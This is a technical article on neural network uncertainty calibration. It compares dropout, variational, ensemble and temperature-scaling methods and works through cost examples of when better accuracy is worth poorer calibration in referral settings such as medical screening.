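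### Fitting the noise to the data

Instead of correcting the probabilities afterwards, engineers can adjust the noise that produces them. Concrete Dropout, the 2017 method of Gal and colleagues, learns the dropout rate p during training. An ordinary dropout switch is either on or off, so a small change in p has no gradient to follow. Concrete Dropout replaces the switch with a smooth one:

d = sigmoid([log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))]/t)

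Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant such as 0.1. The network multiplies the unit's output by 1 − d. The value of d is above one half exactly when u exceeds 1 − p, which happens with probability p, and a small t pushes d close to 0 or 1. The unit therefore drops out about as often as before, but d now changes smoothly with p, so training can adjust p by gradient descent.

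Learning the dropout rate adds only one parameter per layer. But the learned rate maximises a variational bound on the training data, which does not measure calibration on new data. In the one-weight example relating dropout to the amount of data, maximising the bound drove the rate almost to zero and left too little uncertainty.

Laves and colleagues suggest choosing p after training to minimise the NLL on held-out data, although they kept p fixed in their own experiments. With Gaussian dropout, the variance of a layer's output is proportional to p/(1 − p). Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 would therefore double the standard deviation of the noise without changing the layer's average output.

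Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, searched for good dropout rates by training many networks. They used three search methods: grey wolf optimisation and particle swarm optimisation, which move a group of candidate settings towards the best ones found so far, and Bayesian optimisation, which builds a model of how the loss depends on the settings. Each search chose two dropout rates and the sizes of two hidden layers. On heart scans from patients checked for myocarditis, with features from a pre-trained 50-layer network, the results were:

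| Settings | Dropout rates | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Monte Carlo dropout | – | 97.13% | 0.0197 |
| Grey wolf optimisation | 0.24 and 0.49 | 98.60% | 0.0080 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.27 and 0.48 | 98.25% | 0.0109 |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 0.15 and 0.12 | 98.39% | 0.0116 |

Accuracy and calibration improved together, so the original settings were poor for both. Particle swarm optimisation did nearly as well as the other searches with a second dropout rate about a quarter as high, so the searches did not identify a single correct level of noise. Because the searches also changed the layer sizes, the gains may not come from the dropout rates at all. On photographs of cats and dogs the differences were smaller, and in one case the particle swarm settings left accuracy unchanged and raised the ECE from 0.0100 to 0.0110.

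The search minimised the usual loss plus the entropy of each pass. Asgharnezhad and colleagues wanted high entropy on wrong predictions and low entropy on right ones. As written, however, their formula applies the entropy term equally to both, so it rewards confidence even in wrong predictions.

Another method adds noise only to the final layer. In *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first set random weights in that layer to zero at prediction time. Fewer predictions then clustered at very high confidence, but stronger masking also lowered accuracy. They then froze the rest of the network and retrained the final layer with the masks on, so that it could adapt to the missing weights. In their preliminary tests, a few passes through the training data improved calibration while preserving accuracy.

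Their full method adjusts the share of masked weights during this retraining and needs no held-out data. On the training set, it compares average confidence with accuracy multiplied by a constant γ below 1, because training accuracy is too optimistic. If the network gets every training example right, γ = 0.9 amounts to assuming 90% accuracy on new data, so the method depends on a good guess for γ.

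### A calibration term in the training loss

A more direct approach penalises miscalibration during training. Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, added such a penalty to mean-field variational inference. Training minimises

E_q[L(w)] + β KL(q‖p) + λ E_q[C(w)]

The first two terms are the usual average loss and the divergence from the prior. The third is λ times a calibration penalty C, averaged over the random weights. In its basic form, the penalty is

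C = √[(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) κ(rᵢ,rⱼ)]

where rᵢ is the confidence of prediction i, cᵢ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and κ is close to 1 when two confidences are similar and smaller when they differ. Suppose a network makes two predictions with confidence 0.9 and gets one right. The differences are 0.1 and −0.9, the sum of all four products is 0.64, and C is √(0.64/4) = 0.4. This is exactly the gap between a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.5. If both confidences were 0.5, C would be zero. Unlike ECE, the penalty has no bins, so it changes smoothly with confidence and training can follow its gradient.

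Huang and colleagues trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-100 and averaged the predictions of 20 sampled networks, so the noise was on during both training and prediction. The penalty cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of the Bayesian network by about 50% and that of an ordinary network by more than 20%.

This repair involves a trade-off between calibration and accuracy. As Huang and colleagues increased λ, ECE fell and accuracy gradually changed. They chose the λ with the lowest ECE on validation data among those that lowered accuracy by no more than 1.5%. The 50% reduction in ECE therefore comes from a rule that accepts some loss of accuracy. The main comparison covered ordinary and Bayesian networks with and without the penalty, but not temperature scaling, which might have achieved much of the same reduction without lowering accuracy.

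The penalty also has a weakness when it uses the same training examples as the loss. If the network has learned nearly all of these examples, its accuracy on them is close to 100%, so the penalty pushes confidence up. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier alternative that computes the penalty on a separate part of the training data.

Better calibration on familiar images did not necessarily help the network detect unfamiliar ones. To improve detection, Huang and colleagues continued training the network with 6,000 unlabelled images from TinyImageNet and rewarded uncertainty on them. The best achievable detection rate rose to nearly 100%. But the unfamiliar test images also came from TinyImageNet, which made the task easier than detecting something entirely new.

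This extra training can harm calibration on familiar images, so they added a selector that predicts where confidence and accuracy will differ and rejects those inputs. The full method had the best accuracy, calibration and detection only when it rejected more than about half of the familiar images. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), presents the same approach and describes Bayesian learning as a best-effort method with no formal guarantee of reliability.

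### Ensembles with two adjustable constants

Deep ensembles have often improved accuracy and calibration together, but they require a lot of computation and do not guarantee calibration. Heiss and colleagues point out that settings such as weight decay and dropout rate affect how much the networks' predictions differ, yet engineers usually choose these settings without considering this effect.

Their 2026 method, JUCAL, recalibrates the two kinds of uncertainty separately. If f_m contains the scores of network m, and f̄ is the average of these scores over the M networks, the new prediction is

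(1/M) Σₘ softmax([f̄ + c₂(f_m − f̄)]/c₁)

The constant c₁ is a softmax temperature applied to every network and mainly adjusts aleatoric uncertainty. The constant c₂ stretches or shrinks the differences between networks and so adjusts epistemic uncertainty. JUCAL tries a grid of values for both and keeps the pair with the lowest NLL on held-out data.

One constant may not be enough. In an example with two networks, both give yes a logit of 1.05 on a familiar input, but their logits on an unfamiliar input are 4 and 0. The averaged probability of yes is 0.74 for both inputs, so scaling the average changes both by the same amount. With c₁ = 0.7 and c₂ = 2, JUCAL changes the probability to 0.82 for the familiar input and 0.53 for the unfamiliar one. JUCAL can therefore correct both errors if the ensemble was underconfident on the first kind of input and overconfident on the second.

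Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of language models fine-tuned for six text classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. JUCAL lowered the NLL by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. It also cut the number of classes a prediction must list to include the right one with high probability by up to 20%. On most of the datasets, five networks with JUCAL did better than 50 with ordinary temperature scaling. Fitting JUCAL's two constants took a few minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas training the models had taken 3,800 hours on graphics processors.

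Temperature scaling after averaging improved NLL but rarely the other measures. Scaling each network before averaging, with a single constant, also ranked the inputs better and needed shorter lists of classes. Some of JUCAL's advantage over the usual method therefore comes from scaling before averaging, and the rest comes from its second constant.

Scaling after averaging is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of inputs by uncertainty only when there are two classes, although Heiss and colleagues say that it cannot change the ranking. With three classes, for example, the prediction (0.52, 0.24, 0.24) has higher confidence than (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), but scaling with τ = 2 changes their confidences to 0.42 and 0.47, which reverses the order. Such reversals depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, and they carry no information about whether the networks disagreed.

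JUCAL also split the uncertainty more sensibly than fixed-rate dropout did in the one-weight example. With 50 networks, estimated epistemic uncertainty was substantially lower on all six tasks when the networks were trained on the full data rather than a tenth of it, while estimated aleatoric uncertainty did not fall systematically. The experiments used rather large held-out sets, and the two constants may be harder to fit reliably on small ones.

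### Bayesian layers compared with simple scaling

If temperature scaling is nearly free, a Bayesian method has to give better results to justify its cost. Maroñas, Paredes and Ramos (2019), in *Calibration of Deep Probabilistic Models with Decoupled Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared the two on the same trained networks. Their method leaves the large network unchanged and passes its scores through a small mean-field Bayesian network, so only this small part needs several random passes. The results, averaged over several large networks for each dataset, were:

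| Dataset | Accuracy before | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | Accuracy, Bayesian stage | ECE, Bayesian stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.81% | 0.0319 | 0.0090 | 94.64% | 0.0050 |
| SVHN | 96.59% | 0.0135 | 0.0104 | 96.55% | 0.0085 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.36% | 0.1139 | 0.0329 | 74.44% | 0.0252 |
| Birds, 200 species | 76.27% | 0.1322 | 0.0241 | 74.32% | 0.0188 |
| Cars, 196 models | 88.79% | 0.0581 | 0.0180 | 85.34% | 0.0159 |

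The Bayesian stage had the lowest ECE on every dataset. It lost almost no accuracy on datasets with few classes. But on the three datasets with 100 or more classes, temperature scaling had already removed most of the calibration error, and the Bayesian stage lost between 1.9 and 3.5 percentage points of accuracy for a small further improvement. On the cars dataset, accuracy fell by 3.5 points while ECE fell by 0.002. Maroñas and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to the mean-field approximation and expect better approximations to reduce it. They also found individual networks for which temperature scaling made calibration worse, by a factor of three in the worst case.

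Their experiments give some evidence that Bayesian averaging protects against overfitting. They fitted matrix scaling, a linear map from the old scores to new ones, with and without a distribution over its weights. On CIFAR-100, the map with fixed weights had an accuracy of 62.7% and an ECE of 0.339, while the Bayesian version had an accuracy of 72.4% and an ECE of 0.037. Averaging reduced overfitting in a map that was too flexible for its data, although a single temperature did about as well and left accuracy unchanged.

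On a smaller set of networks, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 (0.0082 vs. 0.0138). Dropout was slightly better on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but needed several passes through the full network. Ensembles of separately trained networks did better than both on all three datasets.

Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty*, made a similar comparison on small tabular datasets. They trained networks with two hidden layers of four units on 20 public datasets and one simulated one, all with binary outcomes. They compared a Bayesian network, which used a Gaussian that allows some correlation between weights, with an ordinary network, both uncorrected and with one of three corrections: logistic calibration (a two-parameter relative of temperature scaling), beta calibration (which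 fits a more flexible curve) and isotonic calibration (which fits a rising step function).

The Bayesian network had the lowest NLL on 11 of the 21 datasets, one of the corrections had the lowest on eight, and the uncorrected network on two. The only clearly significant difference was between the Bayesian network and isotonic calibration, which needs more data than these small datasets provide.

Three of the 11 wins are weak evidence about calibration, because the ordinary networks had almost certainly failed to learn anything on those datasets. On the image segmentation data, for example, the ordinary network's NLL was 0.410 before and after every correction. A program that ignores the input and always predicts the overall frequency of a class that makes up one seventh of the data would get exactly the same NLL. The scores on the other two datasets follow the same pattern. Without these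 three datasets, the Bayesian network and the simple corrections each win eight times.

The methods also used unequal resources. Borgohain and colleagues allowed the Bayesian network about twice as many passes through the training data, while the corrected networks used roughly 20% more data because they also had a calibration set. The Bayesian network could be the more practical choice when a dataset is too small to spare any examples for calibration.

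### What rescaling can and cannot fix

Suppose one level of training-time noise gives an accuracy of 92% with an average confidence of 97%, and another gives 90% for both. Raising the temperature τ can lower the first network's average confidence to 92% without changing any of its predictions. Its average confidence then matches its accuracy, which is still higher than the second network's. The two networks present a trade-off between accuracy and calibration only if they are compared before recalibration. Engineers should therefore fit a temperature for each noise level first and then compare the NLL on fresh data.

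This may apply to some of the trade-offs in Ferianc and colleagues' 2023 experiments, where label smoothing improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 but greatly increased ECE. If most of that error was underconfidence, as soft targets would suggest, a τ below 1 would remove much of it. This would need testing, because Ni and colleagues cite evidence that some training methods make a network harder to recalibrate.

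Rescaling a network's confidence cannot add information that its predictions lack. If the network is equally confident in every answer, no correction based on confidence alone can show a user which answers to check.

JUCAL multiplies the differences between networks' logits by a factor c₂. This can separate inputs that had the same confidence, but only if the networks disagree more on the unreliable ones. Dropout passes often agree in gaps between training points. If their logits there differ by 0.1, setting c₂ to 3 raises the difference to 0.3, which hardly changes the prediction. The same factor also magnifies disagreement where the data already determine the answer. Ranking inputs better by reliability requires a better source of disagreement, such as separately trained networks, or a separate measure of how far an input lies from the training data.

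Formal guarantees have the same limit. Huang's thesis turns to conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to produce a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but the sets become uninformative. If a network cannot tell five diseases apart, a reliable set must list nearly all five.

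## When the trade-off is acceptable in deployment

Whether higher accuracy is worth poorer calibration depends on how people use the predictions. If they use only the predicted class, accuracy may be all that matters. If they use the network's confidence to choose which cases a person reviews, a less accurate network with better calibration can be the better choice.

### A worked example

Suppose a wrong decision carries a loss of 10, and referring a case to a person, who is always right, carries a loss of 1. Acting on a prediction that has probability p of being correct carries an average loss of 10(1 − p), which is less than 1 only if p is above 0.9. The system should therefore act on predictions with more than 90% confidence and refer the rest.

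Two networks each classify 1,000 cases. Noise has made network A more accurate but overconfident, and network B less accurate but perfectly calibrated:

| Network | Cases | Confidence | Errors | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.99 | 16 | Act | 160 |
| A | 200 | 0.95 | 34 | Act | 340 |
| B | 800 | 0.98 | 16 | Act | 160 |
| B | 200 | 0.78 | 44 | Refer | 200 |

Suppose model A is right on 95% of 1,000 cases and model B on 94%, and each error costs 10. Acting on all of A's predictions costs 500. Sending B's weaker group of cases to a reviewer brings its total cost to 360, so B is the better choice despite its lower accuracy. If nobody is available to review cases, B's 60 errors cost 600 and A is the better choice.

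Recalibration can remove the conflict. If A's confidence in each group is reset to the observed accuracy, 0.98 and 0.83, A also refers its weaker group and its cost falls to 360. A single softmax temperature might not be enough. In a two-class task, any temperature between 1.34 and 2.09 would lead to the right decisions for both groups, but the temperature with the lowest NLL is just under 1.34. It leaves the weaker group at 90.03% confidence, so A would still act on every case.

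### Conditions for accepting poorer calibration

The first condition is that nobody uses the outputs as probabilities. If they are only compared with a single threshold, overconfidence matters only when it changes a decision. A's weaker group has a confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 83%, so overconfidence is harmful when the threshold lies between those values, which happens when an error costs about 6 to 20 times as much as a referral. At 5 times, A is right to act on the group and costs 250, compared with 280 for B. At 30 times, both networks refer the group and cost 680. But if a doctor combines the stated probability with other evidence, any gap between confidence and accuracy can distort the conclusion.

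The second condition is whether the system can abstain and how accurate the alternative is. If the person reviewing referred cases gets 8% of them wrong, the expected loss per referral is 1.8 and the confidence needed to act falls to 82%. Acting on A's weaker group is then correct, and the loss is 500 for A and 520 for B.

Thirdly, some errors may be more harmful than others. If missing a disease is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, patients should be treated when their probability of disease is above 10%. If a network gives a patient a 5% probability when the true figure is 15%, the patient wrongly goes untreated, even though the network's prediction of "healthy" is the more likely class and counts as accurate. Calibration can therefore matter even when there is no referral.

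The fourth condition is that the held-out data match the deployment data. Suppose accuracy in the stronger group falls from 98% to 88% at a new hospital while confidence stays the same. Both networks still act on those 800 cases, which costs 960, although referring them would cost only 800.

Finally, the uncertainty must tend to be higher on cases the network gets wrong than on cases it gets right. A network that is 94% accurate and always 94% confident would act on every case and cost 600. B saves money because the fifth of cases it refers includes 44 of its 60 errors.

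### Fine-tuned language models on shifted data

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared Bayesian methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data come from different people, places or times than the training data. In one task, they fine-tuned (further trained) versions of DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, to predict the star ratings of product reviews by people who had written none of the training reviews.

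The Bayesian methods kept their noise on at prediction time and averaged ten random passes. Bayes by Backprop, a form of mean-field variational inference, put random weights only in the last layers. The results for new reviewers were:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.5% | 0.067 | 0.815 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 65.7% | 0.020 | 0.789 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 69.5% | 0.154 | 0.898 |
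| Five dropout networks | 66.0% | 0.012 | 0.780 |
| Five Bayes by Backprop networks | 70.9% | 0.105 | 0.748 |

Bayes by Backprop raised accuracy but worsened calibration, while dropout improved calibration and hardly changed accuracy. A shop that sorts every review automatically and treats all mistakes alike should prefer Bayes by Backprop. A shop that sends doubtful reviews to a person would first need to correct the Bayes by Backprop model's confidence, which averaged about 85% when accuracy was below 70%.

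Averaging five Bayes by Backprop networks gave the best NLL despite their high ECE, so these networks were probably much better at telling the ratings apart. Recalibration might therefore let the shop keep this advantage and get better calibration too. A single Bayes by Backprop network was overconfident by 12.8 percentage points on reviewers who also appeared in the training data and by 15.4 points on new ones. If a correction fitted to the familiar reviewers lowered average confidence by the same amount for new ones, only about 2.6 points of overconfidence would remain.

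A correction based on average confidence would work much less well in a second task, which was to decide whether an online comment was toxic. Seligmann and colleagues grouped the comments by the demographic groups they mentioned, and reported results for the group with the lowest accuracy as well as the overall average:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average ECE | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group ECE |
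|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.6% | 0.012 | 42.0% | 0.353 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.8% | 0.007 | 32.6% | 0.417 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.8% | 0.056 | 53.7% | 0.362 |
| SWAG | 87.7% | 0.152 | 44.8% | 0.197 |

SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected late in training, had the worst calibration on average but the best on the worst group. Dropout's rankings were the reverse. SWAG was underconfident overall, which made it less overconfident where it was often wrong. Removing Bayes by Backprop's average overconfidence of 5.6 points would still leave it about 30 points overconfident in the worst group. A model that automatically removes comments from a website could therefore have excellent average calibration and still make confident mistakes about comments that mention one group of people.

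It is unclear why Bayes by Backprop improves accuracy. Seligmann and colleagues tried weaker weight decay in ordinary fine-tuning and restricted dropout and SWAG to the last layers, but neither change raised accuracy to the same level. Ensembles of ordinary networks helped little on the text tasks, probably because their members started from the same pre-trained weights and found similar solutions. In 2026, Heiss and colleagues got better results from ensembles of fine-tuned language models when they recalibrated the average prediction and the disagreement between members separately.

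Larger language models are often fine-tuned by training low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices, while the original weights stay fixed. The 2023 experiments did not include adapters, so the ranking of methods may not hold for models fine-tuned this way.

### When one method improves both, or calibration is uninformative

Some of the image tasks in the 2023 study involved no trade-off. One was to identify 182 animal species in photographs from cameras in new locations. An ordinary network had an accuracy of 70.8% and an ECE of 0.140. An ensemble of ordinary networks reached 75.2% and 0.019, and an ensemble of dropout networks reached 76.3% and 0.014. An engineer who can train and run several networks may not have to choose between accuracy and calibration.

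Low ECE was a poor guide in another task, identifying which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell had received. With a narrow prior, Bayes by Backprop had an ECE of 0.008 but an accuracy of 3.1%. An ensemble of ordinary networks had an ECE of 0.071 and an accuracy of 12.2%. The Bayesian network was well calibrated because its confidence was as low as its accuracy. Someone using it with a 90% confidence threshold would have to refer almost every cell.

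Even the better methods could remain far too confident. When networks classified buildings and land use in satellite images from later years, the ensemble of dropout networks was 35.3% accurate in the region where it did worst, compared with 31.0% for an ordinary network. It also halved the ECE there, from 0.526 to 0.253. But that still left it about 25 points overconfident, which makes it unsuitable for deciding which images a person can skip.

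### Referral in eye screening

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested referral directly in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can cause blindness. They trained 50-layer networks on 35,126 retinal photographs from the United States to detect cases serious enough to threaten sight. They then tested the networks on 42,670 more from the same source and 2,929 from India, where the patients and cameras were different.

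The Bayesian methods used random weights at prediction time and averaged five passes. For each method, the researchers referred the cases with the highest predictive entropy and measured accuracy on the rest:

| Method | US, no referral | US, half referred | India, no referral | India, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
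| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% |

On the US images, dropout was the best of these methods with or without referral. On the Indian images, it was more accurate than mean-field inference when no cases were referred, but four percentage points less accurate when half were referred to a person. The standard errors over six training runs were at most 0.5 points, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

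With half the cases referred, dropout caught 86% of its errors on the US images but only 55% on the Indian images, barely more than the 50% that random referral would catch. Mean-field inference caught 81% and 75%. Using the costs in the worked example, 1,000 Indian cases without referral would cost 1,320 with dropout and 1,590 with mean-field inference. With half of them referred, the totals would be 1,095 and 895, making mean-field inference the cheaper method.

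A standard diagnostic measure, the AUROC for ranking diseased eyes above healthy ones, did not reveal the problem when calculated over all cases. For dropout, it was 91.4% on the US images and 94.0% on the Indian ones. But when the researchers referred the most uncertain 70% of the Indian cases, it fell to 65.3% on the rest. Band and colleagues warn that someone who looked only at the score for all cases could wrongly conclude that the network was ready for automated diagnosis.

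Mean-field inference was not the safest choice for every kind of shift. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 eyes with severe disease. Dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of these cases, while the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. Mean-field inference did worse than the ordinary network and made many mistakes with low uncertainty. Every mistake on these images was a missed disease, and a doctor who reviewed only uncertain cases would not see the mistakes made with low uncertainty.

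Some errors do more harm than others, and that matters here too. Only 19% of the US test images showed sight-threatening disease, so a program that classified every image as negative would be 81% accurate but miss every patient who needed treatment.

### Separating correct and incorrect medical predictions

In 2026, Xu and colleagues measured how well uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions in medical images. Their main test set had 8,483 chest X-rays that showed COVID-19, another type of pneumonia or no disease. The networks used noise at prediction time, and the researchers considered 80 noisy passes a practical balance between stability and computation.

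A prediction counted as reliable if it was correct and certain, or wrong and uncertain. The mean-field network was 95% accurate, but only 43% of its predictions were reliable. Dropout was less accurate, at 93%, but 63% of its predictions were reliable. It also had a larger gap in average entropy between wrong and correct predictions, 0.34 compared with 0.26.

The 43% figure implies that the mean-field network marked at least 52% of the X-rays as uncertain even though it classified them correctly. Even if it had also marked every wrong answer as uncertain, a clinic that reviewed all the uncertain cases would refer 62% of the X-rays. With the costs in the worked example, the total would be 620 per 1,000 images, compared with 500 for acting on every prediction. A different uncertainty threshold might reduce the number of needless referrals.

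Xu and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalises confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers. This raised accuracy to 97% and the share of reliable predictions to 90%. But they trained each network from a single random start. The healthy X-rays also came from a different collection than the diseased ones, so the networks may partly have learned to recognise an image's source.

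Separation can conflict with calibration. A further step after training applied one softmax temperature to confident predictions and another to uncertain ones. This widened the entropy gap from 0.45 to 0.51 but raised ECE from 0.0056 to 0.0100. The share of reliable predictions stayed at 90%, so a clinic using the same threshold would probably refer nearly the same patients. It would gain little from the wider gap, and its probabilities would be slightly less accurate. The adjustment did help detect X-rays of diseases absent from the training data, raising the AUROC from 71.1% to 74.5%.

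Gharoun and colleagues deliberately lower confidence for predictions that are likely to be wrong, which they identify by comparing each image with similar held-out examples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their method reduced the number of confident mistakes while ECE remained competitive with standard recalibration. This can suit a system that uses confidence only to choose cases for review. But if the method lowered confidence for A's weaker group from 95% to 50%, it would mislead a doctor who read the number as a probability, because those predictions are right 83% of the time.

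Overall accuracy can also hide which patients the errors affect. On photographs of skin lesions, Xu and colleagues' network was 85% accurate overall, but its accuracy averaged across the seven lesion types was only 66%. Common moles made up 541 of the 754 test images. When the rarer types include the dangerous ones, as they do here with melanoma, a small gain in overall accuracy is a poor measure of the harm the errors could cause.

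These experiments all used existing images. None of them tested how doctors respond to the uncertainty scores, or whether referral improves patients' health.

### Limited computing power

A phone or a medical sensor may not have time for many random passes. Klein measured prediction times in 2025 on small ARM processors of the kind found in such devices. On one of them, LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, took the following times to classify ten images:

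| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one pass | 0.75 ms |
| Mean-field network, 30 random passes | 1,196 ms |
| Mean-field network, one analytic pass | 10.0 ms |

The analytic pass replaces sampling with calculation. It treats the output of every unit as Gaussian and carries a mean and a variance through the network. If independent weights and inputs have means μ_w and μ_x and variances σ_w² and σ_x², a unit's summed input has

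mean = Σ μ_w μ_x

variance = Σ (σ_w²μ_x² + μ_w²σ_x² + σ_w²σ_x²)

Multiplying a weight of mean 2 and variance 0.25 by an input of mean 3 and variance 1 gives a product with mean 6 and variance 2.25 + 4 + 0.25 = 6.5. The output of a rectified linear unit is not Gaussian, so the method replaces it with a Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

The analytic pass was about 120 times as fast as sampling, but much of the difference came from software. Klein ran the random passes in a general research package and optimised the analytic version for the processor. Thirty passes of the optimised ordinary network would take about 23 ms, plus the time to draw random weights. With equally good software, the analytic pass might therefore be closer to two or three times as fast as sampling for this network.

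The faster method was about as accurate as sampling (98.9% compared with 98.7%) but slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images (AUROC of 0.966 compared with 0.986). The Gaussian assumption can also distort the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In an artificial case with high epistemic uncertainty, it gave the correct total but underestimated the epistemic part by 44%. The method also needed a correction that scaled all the variances.

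The number of passes a device needs depends on its purpose. Klein found that the average entropy of the passes settled quickly, but mutual information needed many more, and regarded 30 as a minimum. A device that only reports confidence may need fewer passes than one that must recognise unfamiliar inputs.

Last-layer ensembles avoid most of the extra computation. They share one network up to the final layer, followed by several output layers trained to give different predictions on unfamiliar examples. With ten output layers on LeNet-5, the number of calculations rose by only 2.7%. Classifying 128 images took 7.9 ms, about the same as with an ordinary network, while ten separate networks took 82 ms.

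Klein also reproduces results by Steger and colleagues on a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits. The last-layer ensemble was 83.5% accurate with an ECE of 0.010, compared with 80.0% and 0.028 for a single network. A deep ensemble of five had a similar accuracy, 83.3%, but an ECE of 0.050. The last-layer ensemble needs less computation than the deep ensemble, and in this test it improved on the single network in both accuracy and calibration. Klein warns, however, that it needs careful tuning and a suitable set of unlabelled images.

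Choosing a simpler approximation saves computation, but it can make a network worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs without lowering its accuracy. On similar digit data, a network with one hidden layer was 96.6% accurate with mean-field inference and 95.8% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.75 with mean-field inference and 0.99 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For a device that will receive unfamiliar inputs, 0.8 points of accuracy would be a poor reason to choose mean-field inference. Changing the network was a better solution, because LeNet-5 with mean-field inference did well on both measures.

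### Measurements to make before accepting the trade

An engineer can check the conditions with five measurements, made after recalibrating every candidate network:

- **Accuracy near the decision threshold**, if anyone uses the outputs as probabilities. With 200 cases, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points when accuracy is 83%, which is usually enough to distinguish it from 90%. If people will read the full range of probabilities, the check should cover that range.
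- **Total cost with and without referral**, if the system can abstain. The calculation should use the reviewers' actual error rate and the number of cases they have time to examine.
- **The number and cost of each type of error**, if errors have different consequences. Separate figures for rare diseases and for different groups of people can reveal harm that the average hides.
- **The same scores on recent labelled data from the place of use**, to check that the held-out data match. This test should use the same device and the same number of random passes as the final system. If someone may alter inputs on purpose, it should also include such attacks.
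- **The share of errors among the referred cases**, to check that uncertainty ranks errors well. If the system refers 20% of cases and catches only about 20% of its errors, it is doing no better than choosing cases at random.
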